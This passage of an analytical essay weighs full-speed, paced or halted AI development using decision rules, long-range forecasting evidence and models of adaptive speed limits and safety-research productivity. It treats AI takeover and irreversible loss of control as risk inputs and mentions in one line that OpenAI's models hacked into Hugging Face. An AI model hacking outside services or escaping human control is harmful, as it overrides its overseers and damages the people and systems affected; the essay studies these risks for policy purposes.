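- Pacing: 0.5 × 85 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 71.5
- Halt: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 25 = 38.5

A confident adviser gives chances of 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1.

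- Full speed: 0.8 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.1 × 70 = 87
- Pacing: 0.8 × 85 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 76.75
- Halt: 0.8 × 40 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.1 × 25 = 38.5

The government should pace if it believes the worried adviser and go at full speed if it believes the confident one.

Published estimates of the danger differ even more than the advisers do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites several. Lifland and colleagues use a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, though only as an example. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, but they give an idea of the range. The next table shows the expected values if the chance of a careless rival stays at 0.1.

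| Total chance of danger | Full speed | Pacing, if three quarters of the danger is fixable | Pacing, if half is fixable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| 10% | 87 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| 25% | 72 | 75.1 | 70.4 |
| 75% | 22 | 63.2 | 49.1 |

If the risk is 10 percent or less, the government should develop AI at full speed, and if it is 75 percent, the government should pace AI development. At 25 percent, the decision depends on how much extra time can reduce the danger, so two people who agree about the risk can still disagree about what to do.

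The halt is worth 38.5 in every row. With the chance of a careless rival still at 10 percent, the halt can have the highest expected value only if the chance of unfixable danger is above about 51 percent. The halt does better for people who value a halted world more. By the worried adviser's probabilities, it beats pacing if h is above about 77.

A careless rival makes full speed more attractive. If the worried adviser raised the chance of a careless rival and lowered the other chances in proportion, pacing would remain the best choice until that chance reached about 43 percent.

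### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Buchak's rule also works with more than two outcomes. A person starts from the worst score, then adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p² and the worried adviser's probabilities, pacing is worth

5 + 0.9² × 40 + 0.8² × 35 + 0.5² × 5 = 61.05

Full speed is worth 32.7, less than the halt at 37.15. With the confident adviser's probabilities, full speed is worth 75.9, pacing 69.6 and the halt 37.15. A cautious government that trusts the confident adviser should therefore still choose full speed, though full speed leads by a smaller margin than under expected value.

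### When later payoffs count for less

So far the scores leave out when the benefits arrive. Suppose that going at full speed also brings early benefits worth 20 in every future, pacing brings 12 and a halt brings none. The scores in the original table come later, so the government multiplies them by a discount factor d. Using the worried adviser's probabilities,

full speed = 20 + 57d

pacing = 12 + 71.5d

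halt = 38.5d

Full speed is better than pacing when 8 > 14.5d, or when d is below about 0.55. If the later payoffs are 50 years away, a discount rate of 1 percent a year makes d equal to 0.607, and pacing is slightly better, at 55.4 against 54.6. At 2 percent a year, d is 0.368 and full speed is better, at 41.0 against 38.3. Full speed becomes better at about 1.2 percent a year, and economists recommend rates both above and below that. However, the strongest reason for discounting is that later generations will be richer. That reason applies to money and not to lives, and most of the later payoff here is whether people survive.

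With discounting, maximin can favour full speed, which is strange because discounting does not make the catastrophe itself any less severe. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, full speed guarantees at least 20, because its early benefits arrive even if a catastrophe follows. The worst result under either pacing or a halt is worth about 15, so a government that cares only about the worst outcome should go at full speed. Minimax regret is less affected by discounting and favours pacing until the rate reaches about 2.5 percent.

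### Finding out before choosing

Suppose the government could learn which future it was in before committing itself. By the worried adviser's probabilities, without the early benefits, it could expect

0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 85

This is 13.5 more than the government can expect from pacing, its best choice without the information. It should therefore wait for an answer that is certain if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 13.5. The information is worth only 6 under the confident adviser's probabilities, because the government would already be fairly sure that full speed is right.

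The information must arrive while the government can still act on it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns both by waiting and by doing. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing is risky because nobody can take the technology back.

### If pacing fixes nothing

Pacing scores well in the original table mainly because it scores 80 in the fixable future instead of ending in catastrophe. If researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, the scores for pacing become 85, 0, 0 and 45. Full speed scores 100, 0, 0 and 70, which is never worse and sometimes better, so in that case the government should discard pacing before applying any other rule.

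Pacing might even increase the danger. Gan separates the risk from running a dangerous model, which builds up month by month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which is the same at any speed. Slowing down without learning anything means running dangerous models for longer before reaching the same abilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that delay without progress in safety only adds exposure.

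Suppose instead that pacing has a chance q of delivering the scores in the original table, and otherwise fixes nothing. By the worried adviser's probabilities, its expected value without early benefits is

71.5q + 47(1 − q) = 47 + 24.5q

This exceeds 57, the value of full speed, when q is above about 0.41. By the confident adviser's probabilities, pacing is not worth it even if it is certain to work.

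A cautious government that doubts pacing should halt instead. Under Buchak's rule, with the worried adviser's probabilities and r(p) = p², pacing is the best choice if q is above about 0.36, and a halt is best below that. So two governments could agree on all the probabilities, including that pacing is unlikely to work, and yet one should speed up while the other should halt.

### What bracketing keeps and drops

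Now suppose the government has no good reason to prefer either adviser's probabilities and treats them as a set. It counts the early benefits separately from the later payoffs and does not discount the later payoffs. The early benefits are the same under both advisers' probabilities, so bracketing always keeps them.

| Comparison | Early benefits | Later payoffs, worried adviser | Later payoffs, confident adviser | Bracketing |
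|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed against pacing | Full speed by 8 | Pacing by 14.5 | Full speed by 10.25 | Drops the later payoffs |
| Full speed against a halt | Full speed by 20 | Full speed by 18.5 | Full speed by 48.5 | Keeps everything |
| Pacing against a halt | Pacing by 12 | Pacing by 33 | Pacing by 38.25 | Keeps everything |

The advisers disagree about whether pacing or full speed has better later effects, so the government leaves those effects out and compares only the early benefits, which favor full speed. Both advisers think a halt is worse than either alternative, so the government counts all the effects when it compares a halt with each of them. Kollin and colleagues designed top-down bracketing to agree with expected value whenever every assignment in the set gives the same ranking.

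Better evidence can leave bracketing without a recommendation. Suppose the government learns that the chance of fixable danger is between 0.2 and 0.3, while the chances of unfixable danger and of a careless rival each stay at 0.1. The later payoffs now favour pacing by between 5 and 14.5, so they no longer drop out. But the early benefits still favour full speed by 8, so the total could favour either option. If further evidence raised the lower end of the range to 0.24, the total would favour pacing on every assignment. As the government learned more about the danger, the recommendation would therefore change from full speed to none, and then to pacing.

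### The rules side by side

Dominitz and Manski stress that changing the list of futures can greatly change a decision, even if the options, the scores and the rule stay the same. The last column of this table shows what happens if the government forgets that the danger might be unfixable. Pacing then beats a halt in every remaining future, so the government discards the halt. For the rules that use probabilities, the government divides the missing probability among the remaining futures in proportion to their existing probabilities.

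| Rule | Original scores | If pacing fixes nothing | Without the unfixable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | Halt | Pacing |
| Minimax regret | Pacing | Full speed | Pacing |
| Good enough, at least 30 | Pacing or halt | Halt | Pacing |
| Good enough, at least 20 | Halt | Halt | Pacing |
| Expected value, worried adviser | Pacing | Full speed | Pacing |
| Expected value, confident adviser | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
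| Buchak's rule, worried adviser | Pacing | Halt | Pacing |
| Early benefits, later payoffs discounted at 1%, worried adviser | Pacing | Full speed | Pacing |
| Early benefits, later payoffs discounted at 2%, worried adviser | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
| Bracketing, both advisers | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |

If the government also left out the fixable future, full speed would be best in both remaining futures, and every rule would favour it. Dominitz and Manski warn that too short a list of futures can make a reasonable option look worse than another in every case, and that too long a list can ignore what people credibly know. They advise making the list realistic, but admit that this only moves the difficulty to deciding what is realistic.

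Pacing appears often in the second column partly because of its starting scores. It gets 80 in the fixable future and loses only 15 if AI is safe anyway. Anyone who doubts either number has good reason to doubt the result.

### Facts that would change the answer

The choice depends largely on how far ahead people can predict and how long the effects last. If evidence could show which adviser was closer to the truth, the government could use expected value with some confidence. If not, it has to rely on rules that need no single set of probabilities. Of three such rules, maximin favours a halt, minimax regret favours pacing, and bracketing favours full speed. Under the worried adviser's probabilities and a 2 percent discount rate, with early benefits included, pacing is better if the later payoffs come within about 30 years, and full speed is better if they come after that.

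The government also needs to know whether researchers would learn how to make AI safe if development slowed down. The 41 percent threshold is based on safety research either succeeding or failing, but the research could also partly succeed. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly risk stays under a cap and that the delay lasts no more than a year. No policy can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

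Finally, the table assumes that the government must stick to its choice. If it could stop a full-speed programme in time to save more than about 36 points in each dangerous future, full speed would be better than pacing under the worried adviser's probabilities. If it could lift a halt as soon as AI was safe to build, and the halt was then worth more than about 81 points in both the safe and the fixable futures, the halt would be the best choice. A wrong first choice does much less harm if the government can easily change course, but its rivals may prevent it from doing so.

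## How far foresight reaches and how long effects last

In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also which national borders would change. The last 25-year forecast period ended in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared all the forecasts with what had happened. Few other studies have measured human foresight over such a long period.

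### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Some of the forecasters specialised in nuclear proliferation or border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers by the "area under the curve", or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

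| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists at every time range, and their lead grew the further ahead they forecast. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all became declared nuclear powers, average chances of 71 to 75 percent of doing so over 25 years, while generalists gave them 51 to 54 percent. Specialists did no better than anyone else at predicting border changes. A likely reason is that building a bomb takes a known set of steps that an expert can watch for, whereas borders move for many different local reasons.

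The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster whose probabilities are all far too low can still get a perfect score. The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. It is the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and in this version always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On borders at 25 years, the forecasters scored about 0.15. Someone who knew in advance that 9 of the 40 borders would change, and gave each a 22.5 percent chance, would have scored 0.17. The forecasts were therefore inside the predictability horizon at 25 years, though not by much. A curve that Tetlock and colleagues fitted to the scores suggests that after just over 50 years the forecasts would be no better than always answering 50 percent.

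Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which change was slow and rare, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. This inflates the scores. Suppose three countries acquire nuclear weapons and three others come close. Pairing each country in the first group with each in the second gives nine pairs, and a forecaster ranks five of them correctly. Her AUC is 0.56, hardly better than guessing. If the researchers add twelve countries like Sweden, which anybody would rank below the three that acquired weapons, she gets all 36 new pairs right. Her AUC rises to 41/45, or 0.91, though she is no better at the hard cases.

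The specialists' lead on proliferation remained when Tetlock and colleagues looked only at hard cases, so easy questions do not fully explain it. But the lead depends on three countries, two of which tested their weapons in the same year.

A good forecasting record in a quiet period is also weak evidence about whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust, because we see only one of the ways history could have gone. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11 percent, and the generalists put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out in the first ten years.

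*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) found that simple statistical models of economic variables were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, meaning that their forecast ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. But these ranges can be very wide. In a random walk, where each year's change is independent of the last, the range for 25 years ahead is five times as wide as the range for one year ahead.

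### Old forecasts that nobody can score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for other evidence from past long-range forecasts. People have made such forecasts for a very long time, but he found it hard to learn much of value from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise, but the data to check them are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one left out 14-year-olds.

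Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50 percent sure of each and a terrible one if they were 90 percent sure. Usually nobody at the time recorded a simple forecast, such as a continued trend, to compare with the elaborate one. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts to get round these problems, but it had several of them too. With so little good evidence, confident claims that people can or can't see far ahead are poorly supported.

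*When Decay Meets Stakes*, an online essay, responds to *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter that David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote for *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). According to the essay, Bernard and Vivalt think near-term forecasts can be informative but become fragile when conditions change. That makes it risky to reach the far future through a chain of shorter forecasts. A reader of the essay points out that if a chain has five steps and each is 80 percent likely to hold, the whole chain has only a 33 percent chance of holding. The reply is that the steps often share causes, in which case the chance is higher. But it could not exceed 80 percent, even if all five steps always held or failed together.

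### Whether AI has brought the horizon closer

Forecasts about AI now differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

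The two dates are for different events, since full automation covers far more than AI research. A fairer comparison is Erdil's 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, leading to AI better than any human expert, before 2029. That is well below the AI Futures Project's range, even though it allows an extra year. The Project's own forecasts have also changed a lot. Before the update, even the author who expected AI to replace top researchers soonest gave only a 50 percent chance of it happening before 2029.

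Past forecasts of AI have done badly over as little as three years. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast the risks of the next century. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range questions. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, according to a 2025 review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better, while someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

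The review covered four AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7 percent chance and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and they all measured the same burst of progress, so the forecasters may have made one mistake rather than four. But it was a large mistake, made by some of the best forecasters available.

The predictability horizon for AI capabilities may well be only a few years. Trends such as the growing length of the tasks AI can complete still give a rough idea of the next year or two. After that, much depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project's main evidence for its new forecast dates is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

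AI also makes other forecasts less reliable. Suppose an economist's range for national income in 25 years has a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome if the economy keeps working much as it always has. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI changes the economy so much that income falls outside the range, the range's overall chance of containing the outcome drops to 72 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance of such a change, it drops to 45 percent. No such upheaval occurred in the period covered by the forecasts of proliferation and borders, which is one more reason to doubt that similar forecasts for 2050 would be as successful.

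### What a lasting difference is worth

Even a poor forecaster could do a lot of good if the difference she made lasted long enough. Tarsney built a model to weigh how long effects last against how hard they are to predict, and uses it to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first, public health work in poor countries, produces about 10,000 years of healthy life, assuming that saving a life costs $3,000 and gives someone 30 healthy years. The second, research on pandemics, might help prevent human extinction. Tarsney biases the comparison against the research by counting only its benefits more than a thousand years from now.

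Let p be the amount by which the research raises the chance that humanity survives those thousand years. Tarsney supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else the whole time, they could raise that chance by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million pays for about two trillionths of that work, p is 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate very low.

The benefit lasts until something nullifies it. If a later catastrophe destroys civilisation anyway, it no longer matters that people survived the earlier danger. It also stops mattering if a new civilisation would by then have arisen to replace the one that died out. With r as the yearly rate of such nullifying events, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), which has the same form as the discount factor for extinction risk. If humanity stays on Earth and produces v years of healthy life annually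 for T years, then

value of the research = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Tarsney sets v at 6 billion and T at 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the value is close to pv/r, or 0.00012/r. If r is 1 percent a year, $1 million spent on research buys 0.012 years of healthy life, or about four days. Research matches the 10,000 years from public health only if r is about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years.

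In another version of the model, people begin settling other stars in a thousand years and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. If n(t) is the number of stars they have settled after t years, and each adds w years of healthy life annually, then

value of the research = p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral runs from 0 to 100 trillion years, when the last stars should burn out. Tarsney sets w at 300 million. The break-even rate is now about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The table shows the value of the research in years of healthy life, so it can be compared with the 10,000 from public health.

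| Yearly rate of nullifying events | If people stay on Earth | If they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 470 billion |

The last column rises steeply because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Between the second and third rows, reducing the rate to a tenth makes the research nearly 10,000 times more valuable.

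Changing p also changes the threshold a lot. If $1 million could cut the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and the Earth and its neighbours came to support a hundred times as much healthy life as the Earth does now, the research would be the better use of the money at any rate below 0.6 percent a year, even if no one ever settled other star systems.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

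Nobody knows r. Tarsney thinks it is probably below 1 percent a year but sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that they hardly matter. A donor might give only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will ever settle other stars, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if they do, r is as low as one in a million. Multiplying 470 billion years of healthy life by both chances gives an expected 470,000 years, 47 times as much as public health would produce. If she maximises expected value, she should pay for the research.

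But the chance that this future comes about and her $1 million is what saves it is only 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Many people doubt that anyone should give up 10,000 years of healthy life for odds like that, and Tarsney is uneasy about it too. He suggests asking how much of the probability of extreme outcomes a person would have to ignore before her choice changed. Under pessimistic assumptions, ignoring chances of around one in a billion billion might be enough, but under optimistic ones she might have to ignore chances as large as one in 100 million.

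Such small probabilities are also very hard to defend. In the model's most extravagant scenario, people surround stars with computers that run simulated minds. Tarsney thinks that anybody who accepts that people will settle other stars should give this at least a one-in-a-million chance. One of his reviewers thought the right figure might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The scenario outweighs everything else in the calculation if Tarsney's figure is used, but adds almost nothing with the reviewer's.

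A government choosing the pace of AI depends less on such small probabilities. If its policy raised humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 0.1 percentage points, that increase would be 50 billion times Tarsney's p. Even if nobody left Earth and the nullifying rate were 1 percent a year, the benefit after those thousand years would be 600 million years of healthy life. The weak point is the assumption that the government knows which policy raises the chance of survival. People who are clueless about that cannot tell whether p is positive or negative, let alone estimate its size.

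### Influencing what lasts

One reply to pessimism about forecasting is that people can influence the far future without predicting its details. Some states of the world, such as extinction or rule by a group that nobody can remove, tend to last once they begin. A person who makes one of these less likely in the next ten years has changed the distant future, even without knowing what will happen in it.

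For this to work, both the state and its alternative have to last. Suppose a country under an entrenched dictatorship has a 1 percent yearly chance of escaping it, and a free country has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of falling into one. If a is the yearly rate of escape and b is the rate of falling in, then

share of the original difference left after t years = e^(−(a + b)t)

After a century, 22 percent of the difference between starting free and starting under the dictatorship remains, and after five centuries only 0.06 percent does. The difference between survival and extinction fades much more slowly, because humanity would not come back from extinction. If the survivors of one danger face a 0.1 percent yearly risk of dying out from another, 61 percent of the difference remains after five centuries.

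Tarsney similarly expects preventing extinction to have longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, since later generations can undo such reforms or might have made them anyway. Advanced AI could reduce this difference. Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died or the soldiers refused to shoot, and a regime with AI police might be vulnerable to neither. That is a good reason to take entrenched power seriously, but we have no record of such regimes from which to estimate how long they would last.

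The same reasoning helps compare the benefits of fast AI development with the harm of a catastrophe. In an online summary of *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers the effect of progress arriving a year early. The value of this generally doesn't increase with how long humanity lasts, but the value of avoiding extinction does. If the earlier progress also makes humanity end sooner, it does harm on balance. Someone who expects a very long future should therefore care much more about whether superintelligence is safe than about whether it comes in 2028 or 2038.

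The reply is weaker when the risks on both sides are lasting states, such as extinction and the authoritarian control of superintelligence that Amodei fears. The government still has to forecast who will build superintelligence, when, and how safely, in order to work out which of these states its policy makes more likely. Forecasts about AI have a poor record, although these would only need to cover the next few years rather than the next few thousand.

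*On the prospects of longtermism* argues that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good. If so, a government should be wary of assuming that the side effects of its policy will cancel out. But racing ahead and halting would both have many side effects, so the argument is not a reason to prefer either.

Thorstad (2021) suggests in *The scope of longtermism* that long-run effects decide what is best in fewer cases than many longtermists suppose. That seems right for most choices, whose effects fade or could be good or bad. A decision that clearly changed the risk of extinction would be an exception.

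### Evidence that would settle it

Part of the disagreement about AI will resolve soon. Suppose someone gives the AI Futures Project and Erdil equal credence, and treats their forecasts of AI that beats top experts as forecasts of the same event. For the chance that this happens before 2028, she uses 50 percent for the Project, the middle of its range, and 20 percent for Erdil, although his figure also includes 2028. If it happens by then, her confidence in the Project should rise from 50 to about 71 percent. If it doesn't, her confidence should fall to about 38 percent. Neither result would show conclusively whose forecasting method is better, because that would take many scored questions.

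*When Decay Meets Stakes* proposes gathering old forecasts of AI benchmark results and plotting their accuracy against how far ahead people made them. This would directly measure how far ahead people can forecast AI progress. Tetlock and colleagues want optimists and sceptics about forecasting to choose hard questions for each other, so that neither side can rely on easy ones. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a tournament in which the forecasting site Metaculus asked 20 professionals and the public to predict measures of technology and social progress over the next century. The early results will show how quickly accuracy falls, but the last will arrive long after people have to make decisions about AI.

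Historians could estimate how often entrenched regimes have fallen and how often free countries have lost their freedom. Those rates would be a starting point for judging how long such political conditions last, even if AI later changed the rates.

The rate of nullifying events is much harder to learn. If a disaster has not happened in n years, we can rule out yearly rates above roughly 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without destroying civilisation, which rules out only rates above about 3.7 percent a year. Tarsney's break-even rate is roughly 280 times lower, even if people settle other stars. Showing from the record alone that the rate is that low would take about 22,000 years without a catastrophe.

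## Whether slowing down brings the knowledge needed

When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, some doctors warned against putting lead in petrol in the 1920s, when engineers could still have chosen another additive. Strong evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children came only in the 1970s, when most of the world's cars ran on leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

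Slowing a technology down is a way out of the dilemma if people learn what they need to know while they can still change course. For AI, they need to know how to build it safely and how dangerous it is at each stage. Carlsmith calls these "safety progress" and "risk evaluation", and a slowdown could bring one without the other.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People can learn about a technology's effects by waiting, without scaling it up. Doctors who follow a drug's first thousand patients for ten years may discover a side effect that takes years to appear, without treating anyone else. People also learn by doing, which means building or using more of the technology. If a side effect strikes one patient in 100,000, a trial with a thousand patients will almost certainly miss it, however long the trial lasts.

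In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about AI's risks over time, and they conclude that it should adopt AI slowly at first and then faster. The published version adds that if the damage from a technology is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

A two-year example shows how this can happen. Suppose a technology has a 0.8 chance of being safe. It produces benefits of 10 a year if it is safe and damage of 20 a year if it isn't, and nobody can withdraw it once it is adopted. Waiting a year will reveal whether it is safe. The expected value of adopting it now is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the expected value of waiting is also 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose the benefits and the damage both double in the second year because the technology becomes more powerful.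 Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 = 12, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. Waiting gives up only the less productive first year and avoids the risk of being stuck with a more dangerous technology in the second.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice changes if society learns by doing. Waiting then delays the benefits without producing any knowledge, so people should generally adopt AI sooner, especially if they can reverse the decision. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument, lists harms that are hard to assess until AI is in real use, such as the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. In an earlier version, Gans (2024) notes that economists usually worry about new technologies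 spreading too slowly.

The argument is convincing for harms like these, which build up visibly and leave time to respond. A country that finds chatbots are damaging its schools can restrict them the next term. The argument does not apply to a harm so large that nobody could respond after it happened once.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about most technologies in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, combines the two in one model. A firm can raise the level of a technology, by developing or deploying more of it, but can't lower it again. Higher levels increase society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. Evidence about which it is can arrive both as the level rises and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because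 it keeps an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level the technology may reach in each period. The regulator works out how far she would take the technology if she controlled it herself, given what she knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm is free to choose any level up to the cap. The cap rises after good news and stays the same after bad news.

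Suppose the next step is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −20 if it is bad. The firm would gain the same 10 but lose only 5, a quarter of the harm. Society is better off taking the step if the chance that the technology is good is above two in three, but the firm will want to take it if the chance is above one in three. A regulator who puts the chance at 0.8 allows the step, because she expects it to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

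Now suppose the firm first runs private tests. There is a one-in-five chance that they reveal a fault, which lowers the chance that the technology is good to 0.2. Otherwise, that chance rises to 0.95. If the firm finds a fault, it holds back, and society avoids a step worth −14. If it finds none, it goes ahead with a step worth 8.5. The average is 0.8 × 8.5 = 6.8, compared with 4 without the tests. A firm that is more willing than society to take risks stops only when society would also want it to stop, so its private knowledge can't make the expected result worse.

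The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how reckless it is. If the firm knows nothing that she doesn't, no policy can do better than she would by controlling the technology herself. The speed limit does at least that well whatever the firm knows, so no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee.

The regulator doesn't need to commit to the speed limit in advance, because at every date the cap is what she would choose then. She could offer the same guarantee while also paying the firm to go right up to the cap, but she would later want to cancel the payments, because without them the firm would be more likely to stop early after finding a fault. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive speed limit offers the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to change her mind.

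These results depend on several assumptions. A firm that feared lawsuits might be more cautious than society and stop too early. The model also has only one firm, and the regulator can see what it does and enforce the cap. Above all, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is good, and people disagree widely about that for AI. If she started at 0.6 in the example, the step would be worth −2 and she would forbid it, even if the firm had private evidence that the technology was good. The guarantee does not limit how much society loses in such a case. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

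In 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Gans observed in Business & Finance that no discernible pause followed. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. A decision that was too risky can still turn out well, so the outcome is only weak evidence that the signatories were wrong at the time.

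### How productive safety research would have to be

Delay may also give researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold in that case, but they do not estimate how fast it would happen. Gan makes this the central question, using a scenario that covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. A regulator promises to keep the risk from each of three companies below about 1.6 percent a month. She also promises to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so the companies have 30 months in all.

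Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would therefore have to halve the danger log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 times. If all the computing power went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. Before rounding, that gives

minimum time = 17.2 / a months

If safety research is as productive as the scenario estimates, it takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, longer than the time available.

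The companies also have to develop the AI within the 30 months. Under Gan's plan, they spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, without making the AI more capable. Then they develop it as they would have at full speed, but a year later. By then they have four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The companies can keep both promises as long as the research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

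Better evidence would reduce the loss from the plan. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the companies could resume development after seven and a half months and use 39 percent of their computing power for customers from then on. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, and the risk would stay at 8 percent.

All these figures rest on judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's delay come from an illustration by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so Gan estimates this from the same illustration, in which good regulation cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Because the model assumes that extra time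 makes AI safer, its results are not evidence that it does. They are more useful for judging how productive the research would have to be.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can add danger by keeping risky models running for longer. In Gan's scenario, requiring companies to reserve computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making them use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the companies come back with more computing power and get through the dangerous stages faster. That result assumes developing AI twice as fast only doubles the danger per month, but a rush after a pause could easily more than double it.

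### How much time the pacing rules would buy

The rules that Gan compares are based on four proposals that Lifland and colleagues made in August 2026:

- a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers;
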